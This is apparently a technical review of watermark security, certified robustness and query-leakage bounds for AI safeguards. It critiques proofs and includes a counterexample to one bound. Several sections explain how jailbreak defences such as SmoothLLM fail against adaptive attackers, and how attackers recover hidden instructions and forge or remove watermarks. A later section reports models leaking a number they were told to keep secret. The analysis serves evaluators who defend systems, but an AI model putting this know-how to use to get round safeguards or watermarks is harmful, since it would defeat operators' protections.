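Effective key length measures the adversary's chance of success after a chosen number of observations. Gesny and Giboulot instead use a security ratio, η, which is the number of observations an adversary needs to beat a random guess, divided by L, the dimension of the watermark space.

Dividing by L makes systems of different sizes easier to compare, but it hides the number of images involved. A ratio of 1 would mean L images, which is 8,192 for Sana and 262,144 for Z-Image, two of the diffusion models tested. An evaluator who knows how many images an adversary could collect therefore needs N as well as η.

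Gesny and Giboulot put the ratio at about 1 for the keyless systems PixelSeal, VideoSeal and TrustMark, charitably assuming that the decoder's last layer is secret. They put it at infinity for their own keyed design, Secure Neural Watermarking (SNW). SNW's key is a secret set of directions in a 768-dimensional space, and the embedder writes the message along those directions. At the recommended setting, as with their watermark for diffusion models, marked images vary equally in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot reveal the secret ones.

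The infinite ratio therefore holds only against estimators that rely on variances and correlations. If one estimator succeeds after N observations, the adversary needs at most N, and a better estimator could lower that number. A security ratio based on one estimator is thus an upper limit on security, and an infinite upper limit does not exclude any level of security. The key lengths that Bas and Furon calculated after observations are also upper limits, because they too rely on one estimator, principal component analysis.

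Gesny and Giboulot consider security broken as soon as the estimator reveals a single component of the key, but using the whole key could take many more images. A finite ratio can therefore understate security against that estimator while overstating it against all the others.

The ratios of 1 and infinity are also based on different assumptions about what the adversary observes. In the attack on the keyless systems, she marks L + 1 images with messages she chooses and solves a set of linear equations for the secret layer. In the analysis of SNW, she has other people's images and does not know their messages. If she knew the messages, she could set up similar equations for SNW's secret directions and estimate the key from a finite number of images, so the ratio of infinity should not be applied to that case.

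The ratio also doesn't cover attacks that need no key. Gesny and Giboulot took the difference between a marked image and its original, added it to an unrelated image, and measured how much of the message the decoder could still recover. In an early version of SNW, 86.5 of 678 bits of capacity survived the transfer, compared with 0.8 of 233 bits for PixelSeal, which has no key. Further training reduced SNW's figure to 0.2 bits. This training did not involve the key, so the security ratio could not have revealed the weakness or the fix.

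### Whether robustness costs security

Making a watermark more robust does not necessarily make its key easier to guess, even if the watermark accepts approximate keys. Of Bas and Furon's two small schemes, the more robust one also had the longer effective key.

This happens because the two methods put the marked content in different places. Both begin by pushing it into the cone at right angles to the boundary. The more robust method then moves it parallel to the cone's axis, which strengthens the part of the signal that points along the key but keeps the content away from the axis. The other method, used in Broken Arrows, keeps pushing away from the boundary until the content reaches the axis, where more keys detect it.

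This comparison covers only random noise. Furon and Bas designed the Broken Arrows method with a worst-case attack in mind, and it had the shorter key. Greater key security may therefore have reduced adversarial robustness, which Bas and Furon did not measure in that paper.

*Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems* confirms a trade-off between robustness and security for quantisation and spread-spectrum watermarks. Within each scheme, a stronger watermark had a shorter key. The paper also reports that, at a fixed watermark strength, a longer secret vector makes spread spectrum less secure, probably because the decoder can average out the original content over more numbers and so can work with a cruder approximation of the vector. *A New Measure of Watermarking Security* then shows that, at some settings, an improved form of spread spectrum is both more robust and more secure than the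 ordinary form. Strengthening an existing watermark should therefore be expected to reduce its key security somewhat, but changing the embedding method may improve both robustness and security.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Watermarks Leak* that training for robustness to distortion makes the embedding network amplify the watermark or spread it over more of the image, and that this redundancy lets an adversary extract the pattern. They found similar patterns in different images carrying the same kind of watermark, and report removing and forging watermarks using a single marked image.

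Their experiments are good evidence that these robust watermarks leak, but weaker evidence that robustness is the cause. A system with no secret key would also be expected to repeat its pattern from image to image, and Tarhini and colleagues blamed the missing key when they forged a mark from one image. The paper's mathematical argument shows only that a message needs a stronger signal to get through more noise, and that beyond some point the signal must become visible. The claim that these visible traces reveal enough to forge a mark rests on the experiments.

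For SNW, Gesny and Giboulot conclude that the trade-off depends on how fully the watermark uses the available space. The embedder turns each message into a codeword, a longer string that includes the error correction. If the codeword is shorter than the number of dimensions, the message occupies only some directions, which stand out unless the embedder puts energy into random noise in the others. A codeword that fills the space needs no such noise, so all the energy can go into the message.

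The table applies their formulas to a 768-dimensional space. It assumes that the decoder recovers a vector whose cosine similarity to the embedded one is 0.9 for undisturbed images and 0.7 for heavily disturbed ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The adversary has undisturbed images.

| Codeword length (bits) | Energy spent on the message | Capacity, undisturbed (bits) | Capacity, heavily disturbed (bits) | Images needed for principal component analysis |
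|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 255 | 188 | 768 |
| 256 | 50% | 243 | 124 | about 2,200 |
| 256 | 40% | 232 | 105 | about 18,000 |
| 256 | 33% | 221 | 91 | unlimited |
| 768 | 100% | 662 | 274 | unlimited |

Hiding the key from principal component analysis roughly halves the capacity that survives heavy disturbance when the codeword is 256 bits long. It does not reduce that capacity at 768 bits, where the capacity is higher than in any other row.

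SNW had a large advantage in practice. It kept more capacity than PixelSeal under every ordinary edit that Gesny and Giboulot tested except the heaviest crop, which left SNW with 102 bits and PixelSeal with 144. At equal watermark power, SNW's marks were slightly more noticeable by a standard measure of perceived difference (0.0047 against 0.0034 for PixelSeal).

Their watermark for diffusion models shows that the effect of key security on reliability can also depend on the amount of noise. One setting reads each bit from the sign of a number, as Gaussian-Shading does. Another uses a grid with cells 1.6 wide and puts the marked numbers at the centres of the cells, which hides the key from principal component analysis. By their formulas and the noise they measured for Sana, the grid setting misreads about 8% of bits in undisturbed images, compared with 14% for the sign setting. After JPEG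 compression at quality 50, the grid setting misreads 22% and the sign setting 18%.

Comparisons with older watermarks are also evidence against a general rule that more robust watermarks are less secure. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares modern neural watermarks with classical ones. In their later paper on SNW, Gesny and Giboulot write that classical schemes seem to survive compression, filtering and similar edits as well as neural ones do, while being far less vulnerable to attack. The main advantage of neural watermarks is that they can survive both cropping and rescaling, which classical designs have struggled to do. However, much of the vulnerability in this comparison is to crafted changes to the image, so it concerns adversarial robustness more than key secrecy.

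## Checking whether a proof covers an adaptive adversary

Most of the security figures discussed so far depend on which attack or estimator someone tried. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but only for the disturbances named in its theorem. An evaluator therefore needs to check which disturbances those are and whether the theorem still holds if the adversary chooses them after seeing some of the safeguard's outputs, because a theorem that covers only disturbances chosen in advance can look almost the same.

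### A guarantee built from random noise

Randomised smoothing uses random sampling to guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an input will alter a classifier's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise. Their method builds a smoothed classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common answer.

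Suppose there are two classes, and the original classifier assigns noisy copies of an image to the top class with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image less than a distance R away:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the smoothed answer changes only if the top class's share of the cloud falls to one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the classifier that loses this share fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Even for that classifier, the share stays above one half until the move reaches R. In the example, a move of 0.58 leaves the top class with at least 88% of the copies.

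The certified radius has the same expression as Ford and colleagues' noise-to-distance formula, with a failure rate of 1 − p. But their formula only estimates a distance for the original classifier, while the smoothing theorem guarantees a minimum distance for the smoothed one, whatever the shape of the boundary. A developer who measures noise failures and then deploys the original classifier can't claim the certified radius.

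The theorem covers an adaptive adversary because it applies to every change shorter than R, whether the adversary found the change by luck, by studying the weights or by sending a million queries.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates a lower bound by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 95% lower bound is 99.7%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.37. If a million copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to 2.26. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong (5% in this example), which the evaluator should report with the radius.

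The guarantee applies only to the stated measure of distance, which here is the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. Brightening every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by one step, which nobody would notice, is a distance of 1.52. The certificate doesn't cover that change because its radius is only 1.16.

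Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could certify correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images, within 1.0 for 37% and within 3.0 for 12%. The classifier they used for the largest distance correctly classified only 44% of unperturbed images. These percentages are averages over a test set, so an adversary who can choose the starting image can pick one that has no certificate.

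### How far certificates reach for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for text, because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and a number like 0.3 can't be added to a word. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the model's replies and takes a majority vote.

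*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If each of N altered copies independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that the defence holds is:

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With nine copies, the defence holds 90% of the time when α is 0.7 but only 27% of the time when α is 0.4, so in the second case the vote weakens the defence.

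The value of α comes from an assumption about the attack. The certificate requires the adversarial part of the prompt to be "k-unstable", meaning it stops working once k or more of its characters change. The image theorem has no such condition. An adversary who knows about SmoothLLM can look for a prompt that survives more changes, and the certificate doesn't apply to that prompt.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the condition rarely holds even for known attacks. The success rates of two well-known attack methods declined exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the condition with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability once k characters change, and bases its bounds on the observed decline. This is more realistic, but a new attack's success rate could decline more slowly than the rates used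 to set the bounds.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis that applies to any smoothing defence. It also presents a defence that works on closed models and reports that it is effective against adaptive attacks. An evaluator should treat that result as experimental evidence and check separately what the theorem assumes about the attack. Even an unconditional certificate against changes to a few characters would not cover an attack that rewords the whole prompt.

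### Watermarks that an efficient observer cannot detect

Cryptographers prove a different kind of guarantee for watermarks, one that limits the adversary's computing power instead of the size of a change. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define undetectability through a test. An adversary, A, gets access to either the original model or the watermarked one, and may choose each prompt in the light of earlier replies. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient adversary:

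|P(A answers "marked" with the marked model) − P(A answers "marked" with the original)| ≤ negl(λ)

The security parameter, λ, is a number the owner can increase, such as the key length. An adversary is efficient if their running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. "Negl" stands for negligible, meaning that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ as λ grows.

Undetectability also protects the key. Anyone who could work out a usable detection key from the outputs could run the detector and tell the two models apart, which the definition rules out. This protection is weaker than perfect secrecy, under which even an observer with unlimited computing power learns nothing. It also describes only what happens as λ grows, so it doesn't establish how secure a key of any particular length is.

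The construction relies only on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The watermarking program generates text normally until the text contains enough randomness, then uses that passage and the secret key to select later tokens so that the choices look random to anyone without the key.

The guarantee applies only to text with enough randomness. Christ, Gunn and Zamir measure randomness as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the text. A passage of 40 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has 40 bits. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the text of the Gettysburg Address. A correct answer contains almost no randomness, so the program can't mark it without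 changing it, and a detector that flagged it would also flag Lincoln's original.

An undetectable watermark may still be fragile. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark survives cropping, but the detector needs a long enough unchanged passage. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable.

### Pseudorandom codes and the errors they tolerate

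In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) aimed to combine undetectability with resistance to editing. Error correction needs redundancy, which normally creates detectable patterns. In a pseudorandom code, an efficient observer without the key can't distinguish any feasible number of codewords (encoded strings) from random strings. The key holder can still decode the codewords after errors.

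A developer can watermark a generative model's output by replacing the random numbers the model uses with a codeword. The detector works backward from the finished text or image to estimate which numbers the model used, then tries to decode the estimate. The watermark is undetectable because the codeword is pseudorandom, and error correction makes it robust.

Christ and Gunn's code hides a secret list of parity checks, which are sets of positions whose bits must add up to an even number. A random string passes half of the checks on average. If each check covers t positions and an edited codeword has a share p of wrong bits, it passes a share of:

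½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ

With 10% of the bits wrong, the codeword passes about 76% of checks that cover 3 positions, 55% of those that cover 10 and 50.6% of those that cover 20. Shorter checks therefore tolerate errors better, but they are also easier to guess because there are fewer sets of positions to try. A string of 1,000 bits has about 166 million sets of 3 positions and about 3 × 10²³ sets of 10. To balance the two, Christ and Gunn let the size of the checks grow with the logarithm of the code's length.

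The basic code tolerates any pattern of substitutions that affects less than a fixed share of the bits, provided the errors do not depend on the key. That share can be any value below one half. For text, the theorems cover random substitutions at any constant rate below one half, and cropping that leaves enough randomness. They also cover random deletions if the text has few repeated words. People don't delete words at random when they edit a paragraph, so an evaluator shouldn't describe the result as robustness to editing in general.

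The security proof relies on a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Someone receives many sums of secret bits, each reported only as odd or even, with some reported wrongly. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently distinguish these answers from random bits. Christ and Gunn need either a strong version of this assumption, in which LPN resists attacks whose running time grows as 2^√n, or the ordinary version together with a newer assumption called planted XOR. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) later showed that a weaker form of planted XOR is enough at a range of noise levels.

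### When edits depend on earlier outputs

A long response contains several codewords, and Christ and Gunn at first overlooked that the errors in one part can depend on the codewords in earlier parts. Their theorem did not allow for this dependence. They corrected their proof by masking each codeword with a random string before embedding it.

The same problem arises across conversations, since a user sees many outputs before deciding what to edit. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) calls robustness oblivious if the errors can't depend on the keys or on codewords the adversary has already seen, and adaptive if the adversary can obtain codewords before choosing the errors.

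An evaluator can't infer a watermark's adaptive robustness from its oblivious robustness, as an artificial example proves. A developer could alter a robustly watermarked model so that it leaves its reply unmarked whenever the prompt is itself watermarked. An adversary who must act without seeing outputs can't produce such a prompt, so the watermark remains as obliviously robust as before. But an adversary who can see outputs can feed one reply back to the model and get unmarked text without editing a word.

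In the formal definition, the owner draws the keys and gives the adversary the public one, which is enough to create codewords but not to detect them. The adversary chooses a message m, the randomness used to encode it and an error e. A code of length n is adaptively δ-robust if every efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of success:

P(the altered codeword does not decode to m, and e changes at most δn bits) ≤ negl(n)

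There is also a version for codes without a public key. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes it as a game in which the adversary requests codewords from the owner and then submits an altered string.

Alrabiah and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code meets the definition for any δ below one half if the detector only has to recognise the mark. If the code carries a message, the limit is one quarter. Two codewords with different messages agree in about half of their positions, so someone can construct a string that differs from each in only a quarter of the positions, and that string can't decode to both messages. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) makes the general point that pseudorandomness can hide a code without raising the limit on how many errors the code can tolerate.

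The proof works because a huge number of possible parity checks fit the public key, and the adversary can't tell which of them the owner holds. Any small enough error leaves clearly more than half of all these checks satisfied, so it almost certainly leaves more than half of the owner's checks satisfied too. If the adversary learns the secret checks, the argument no longer holds, and they can defeat the detector by changing a vanishingly small share of the bits.

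A public detector gives the adversary another source of information. Alrabiah and colleagues define ideal security for this case as requiring that codewords look random, strings within δ of an earlier codeword decode to its message, and all other strings fail to decode. A code can be too robust to meet this definition, because a decoder that sometimes accepts strings beyond the limit may leak information about the key. They solve this with a decoder that reconstructs the original codeword and rejects any string more than δ away from it.

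Ideal security also covers forgery, in which someone studies marked outputs to create a false match. The usual soundness guarantee covers only a fixed text chosen without reference to the key, such as an essay by a student who has never used the model. Such a text has a negligible chance of triggering the detector.

Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach define adaptive robustness for the finished text instead of the code. The adversary sends any prompts they like and then produces a text, perhaps from pieces of several replies. The watermark fails if the text still resembles enough of the model's output but the detector doesn't recover the mark. A separate condition defines "enough", so an evaluator has to read that condition even when a proof is described as adaptive. For example, they proved that the 2023 watermark is adaptively robust, but only for texts that retain a sufficiently random passage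 almost word for word. They also withdrew an earlier claim that, for certain watermarks, ordinary robustness implies adaptive robustness.

The paper's main construction traces text to individual users without a separate key for each. If users don't collude, a service with 180 million of them needs a 28-bit identity number for each user and 56 keys in total, two for each bit. This partly answers Gesny and Giboulot's objection that an owner can't know which user's key to try. However, tracing needs much more text than detection, especially if several users combine their outputs. By the paper's formula, protecting against ten colluding users instead of two takes roughly 280 times as many passages.

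### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to an adversary who has the detection key and unlimited computing power. Its code tolerates a constant rate of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the adversary chooses the worst possible ones. An owner could therefore let anyone check for the watermark without making it easier to remove. The guarantee covers only removal, so someone with the detection key may still be able to forge watermarks unless the design separately prevents it.

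The new code uses secret permutations to reorder the positions and relabel the symbols of its codewords, and it adds noise. Its pseudorandomness depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, which follows from an earlier conjecture used in private information retrieval. The paper shows that leaving out any one of these three steps can make the code insecure.

| Watermark or code | Assumption behind its secrecy | Edits covered | What the edits may depend on |
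|---|---|---|---|
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | One-way functions | Cropping, and changes that leave a long passage almost intact | Earlier outputs |
| Christ and Gunn, text watermark | LPN, in a strong form or with planted XOR | Random substitutions and deletions, cropping | Neither the key nor earlier outputs |
| Alrabiah and colleagues | LPN, in a strong form | Substitutions in under half of the bits, or a quarter with a message | Earlier outputs and, with ideal security, detector responses |
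| Christ, Golowich and colleagues | Permuted codes conjecture | A small constant rate of any insertions, deletions and substitutions | Everything, including the detection key |

The strongest guarantee in the table covers few edits when the text has little randomness. For a text watermark with α bits of randomness per token, the edit rate it provably tolerates is roughly proportional to the seventh power of α, so halving the randomness cuts the rate by a factor of about 128. The construction also has no public encoding key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) develops public-key codes for edits, but describes the theory in this area as "far from satisfactory".

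The LPN assumption has held up better than its use in practice. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) cites a 2003 algorithm that solves the problem using a number of equations that grows as 2^(n/log n). Ignoring constants, that exponent is about 750 for n = 10,000, whereas the strong assumption only rules out attacks with an exponent of about 100. An evaluator should still date any statement about an assumption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found new quantum methods for attacking two encryption standards. The attack would take far too many resources to carry out and concerns lattice problems, not LPN, but it shows that AI models can now contribute to this kind of research.

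Security guarantees that hold as codes grow may offer little protection at the lengths people use. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that Christ and Gunn's code needs more than 2²⁴ bits, about 17 million, to reach 128-bit security against one removal attack. They put the longest output of a leading language model at 2¹⁵ tokens, about 33,000. At some settings, they could detect the watermark with about four million operations. They also found that ordinary text from the model they tested contained too little randomness for the original decoder to detect the watermark.

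The newer code does better, but only for responses longer than a typical reply. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) estimates how many marked responses someone without the key would need to distinguish the code from random strings. For 300-word responses from GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, the number ranged from 2²⁹ (about 540 million) to 2⁵⁸, depending on the model and the noise. Raising it to 2¹²⁸ would require responses of about 1,000 to 1,600 words from GPT-2 and 3,500 to 4,400 from Llama-2-7B.

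These figures assume that the adversary knows which of the model's choices carry the code. They come from a formula that Liu and Sakzad checked in experiments with very short codes, where 500 to 1,000 responses were enough. The figures apply to a single method, and a better one could need fewer responses. The result does not contradict the permuted codes conjecture, because the number of responses still grows faster than any polynomial in the code's length. Detecting the mark would not necessarily help anyone remove it, since the robustness theorem for this code allows the adversary to have the key.

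## Estimating leakage from language-model safeguards

A watermark's owner draws its key from a known set, so researchers can calculate how much each marked output reveals about the key. Refusal training has no such key, but an adversary can still learn from the model's replies. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) is the closest published counterpart to the watermark calculations, an attempt to calculate the minimum number of queries an attack needs from the information in each reply. Its experiments are informative, but its main theorem fails for yes-or-no targets, such as whether a jailbreak succeeds.

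### The signal, the target and the claimed bound

Kaneko and Baldwin define the signal, Z, as everything the adversary observes from one query, which may include the reply, its token probabilities and the model's visible reasoning. The target, T, is something the adversary does not know before the reply arrives, such as whether the model will comply with a harmful request. The leakage per query is the mutual information between Z and T, written I(Z;T) and measured in bits.

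They claim that any adversary who wants an error probability of at most ε needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

For adaptive adversaries, the theorem uses the largest leakage that any single query can produce. With a leakage of 0.1 bits per query and an error of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of 67 queries. Doubling the leakage halves the minimum.

MBZUAI, the authors' university in Abu Dhabi, promoted the formula as a practical tool. Its piece *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) suggests that a developer who reveals more per reply can compensate with stricter query limits. That advice is safe only if the formula gives a true minimum.

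### Results on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They studied attacks meant to recover a model's hidden instructions, obtain harmful replies, or recover text they had trained the model to forget. Recovered text counted as a success if it scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. A reply counted as harmful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

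The paper compares four levels of disclosure: the reply alone, the reply with token probabilities, the reply with visible reasoning, and all three together. Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries with the reply alone, about a hundred with probabilities, and a few dozen with visible reasoning. These figures are rough, and the paper gives the reduction in queries from revealing both extra signals as about tenfold in one place and ten- to a hundredfold in another.

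For each model, Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, non-adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
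| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

Revealing extra signals unsurprisingly did not speed up the non-adaptive attacks, since they ignored those signals. The cap of 2,000 queries may also have flattened their slopes by hiding differences between the slowest attacks.

### A one-query counterexample

Suppose the target is equally likely to be yes or no, and a single reply reveals it. The leakage is 1 bit, and the adversary needs one query to learn the answer with certainty. But for an error of 0.001, the formula gives log₂(1,000), or about ten queries.

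The mistake is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates information to the chance of a wrong guess. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), a paper on evaluating jailbreaks, uses the inequality correctly. For a target with K possible values, it requires the total leakage from all N replies to satisfy:

I(Z₁…Z_N; T) ≥ H(T) − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1)

H(T) is the adversary's initial uncertainty, and h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For a yes-or-no target with equally likely answers and an error of 0.001, the required leakage is 0.989 bits. It cannot exceed the adversary's initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit for this target.

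Kaneko and Baldwin start from the same inequality. They observe that the uncertainty left by a small error is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the total leakage must be at least log₂(1/ε). But an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty implies only that the leakage is at least H(T) − log₂(1/ε), which is negative in the example.

The table compares the claimed minimum with the one from Fano's inequality, for an error of at most 0.001.

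| What each reply reveals | Leakage per reply (bits) | Claimed minimum | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no target, always correctly | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A yes-or-no target, correctly 90% of the time | 0.53 | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| One digit of a four-digit code | 3.32 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One digit of a twelve-digit code | 3.32 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The second row shows that the problem also arises when replies are imperfect. If each reply is independently correct 90% of the time, the majority of nine replies is wrong only 0.09% of the time, yet the formula implies that reaching that accuracy takes at least 19 replies.

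For long secrets, the formula errs in the other direction, giving a bound that is true but can be far too weak, as the twelve-digit code shows. Kaneko and Baldwin derive a separate, valid bound for a target with K equally likely values, N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I(Z;T), but replace it with the simpler formula once K is large enough (about 2,000 at an error of 0.001).

The formula could mislead an operator most seriously about yes-or-no targets. If each query leaks 0.5 bits, the formula implies that an adversary needs at least 20 queries to reach an error of 0.001, while Fano's inequality guarantees only that the adversary needs at least two.

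When replies about a yes-or-no target are noisy, the number of queries grows with log(1/ε), but mutual information does not set the rate. *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability* bounds the error using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of replies differs depending on whether the answer is yes or no. In the 90% example, the divergence is 2.54 bits, nearly five times the mutual information. Kaneko and Baldwin confuse the two quantities in their second theorem, which is meant to show that an adversary can match their bound. For yes-or-no targets with noisy replies, their formula is closer to a sufficient number of queries than to the minimum.

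Kaneko and Baldwin's formula also has no term for the number of possible answers. A twelve-digit code takes more queries than a four-digit code at the same error because there are more possibilities to rule out. Established theory treats the number of possible answers and the acceptable chance of error separately. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) gives bounds that account for each when an observer chooses each measurement based on earlier results.

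The proof has another gap for adaptive adversaries. It assumes that no later reply can leak more, on average, than the most informative query could at the start, but a reply can leak more once the adversary has learned something. Suppose a system answers yes only if the first digit of a code is 7 and the second is odd. The answer leaks 0.29 bits on average to someone who knows nothing about the code, and one bit to someone who already knows that the first digit is 7. A safe maximum has to allow for everything the adversary might have learned.

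In the final version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Kaneko and Baldwin changed some of their assumptions but kept the theorem and the faulty step. No correction appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Other researchers have reused the bound in *Spore* (2026), a study of how models leak private data. The study infers the number of bits leaked per query from how quickly an attack's failure rate falls. It reports more than 1 bit per query for GPT-5.4, approaching 1.5. But the same calculation would give 1.5 bits per query for independent attempts that each succeeded 65% of the time, even if the adversary learned nothing from one attempt that helped with the next.

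### What the measurements still show

The query counts do not depend on the theorem. They are good evidence that, for these models and attacks, an adaptive adversary who sees probabilities or reasoning needs far fewer queries than one who sees only replies. An evaluator should therefore test a safeguard with the attacker seeing the same information that users will see. A result obtained with the reasoning hidden may not hold for a product that displays it.

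The slopes are weaker evidence for a general law. An attack that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt needs about 1/p queries on average, and the entropy of its success flag also depends on p. If p rises from 0.1% to 1%, the average number of queries falls from 1,000 to 100, while the flag's entropy rises from 0.011 to 0.081 bits. The slope on logarithmic scales is about −1.2. A slope near −1 could therefore arise even if the adversary learned nothing from earlier replies.

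What the extra signals add in the jailbreak tests is also unclear. A classifier uses the reply to label the attack a success or failure, and the adversary sees the reply at every level of disclosure. If the signal and the success label come from the same query, as the paper's definitions suggest, the reply determines the label, so the other signals cannot add information about it. In that case, the reported increase of about half a bit from probabilities or reasoning might reflect a higher success rate, or signals that were easier for the estimator to use.

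The evidence on randomness is mixed. Kaneko and Baldwin found that making a model's word choices less random reduced the estimated leakage and increased the number of queries needed for an attack. *Spore* found no clear change in its own attack's performance across the randomness settings it tried. Reducing randomness may therefore not slow every attack.

### Why a success flag is not a key

A success flag indicates whether a particular attempt succeeded and, unlike a watermark key, is of no use on other content. The adversary is trying to make the attempt succeed, not to guess whether it will.

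Kaneko and Baldwin define ε as the chance that the attack fails, but their proof bounds the chance that the adversary guesses T wrongly. After a plain refusal, the adversary knows exactly what T is and guesses it correctly, even though the attack has failed.

The same confusion can make a useless safeguard look perfect. If a filter lets every harmful request through, the outcome is certain in advance. The replies therefore add no information about it, and the leakage is zero. The formula then gives an infinite minimum number of queries, even though the first query succeeds.

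Hidden instructions and forgotten text are more like keys, because each is a fixed string that the adversary wants to recover. But even in those tests, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated information about whether recovery succeeded, not about the string. Their valid bound for targets that can take many values therefore remains untested.

Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates may also be too low. They trained a neural network to estimate leakage in three ways, each designed to give a lower bound, and used the highest. They call this conservative, but a safety claim needs an upper bound on leakage. Suppose an adversary wants to recover a 100-bit secret with an error of 1%. If the estimated leakage is 0.1 bits per query, the valid bound implies that the adversary needs at least 980 queries. If the true leakage is 0.5 bits per query, that minimum is only 196, so the underestimate makes the safeguard look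 five times harder to defeat than the evidence supports.

MBZUAI acknowledges that the leakage estimates are approximations. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) uses learned estimates more cautiously, to rank conditions and to distinguish real data pairs from shuffled ones. It says they are not "certified absolute mutual-information values". Evaluators can likewise use such estimates to compare versions of a safeguard, without converting them into a guaranteed number of queries.

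### Leakage about a fixed secret

A more recent study more closely resembles the watermark calculations because its target stays the same across queries. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret and gave them unrelated tasks. All eight refused direct requests for the number, with no leaks in 160 queries. The researchers then measured how much the models' replies to the unrelated tasks revealed about the number.

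A two-digit number has 6.64 bits of entropy. After the adversary saw the replies, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked almost nothing, with 6.62 and 6.52 bits remaining. These figures are the best cases for the adversary across several tasks and estimation methods.

The results also show that a learned estimate can understate leakage. For both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best method identified every two-digit number in the test set, so the true uncertainty must have been close to zero. The estimated uncertainty was 2.06 bits because it also depended on the method's confidence in its correct answers.

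An evaluator can use Fano's inequality to calculate a minimum leakage from an adversary's success rate. When the secret was a four-digit number, the best method recovered it exactly 82% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. This implies that the replies leaked at least 10.2 of the secret's 13.3 bits, apart from sampling error.

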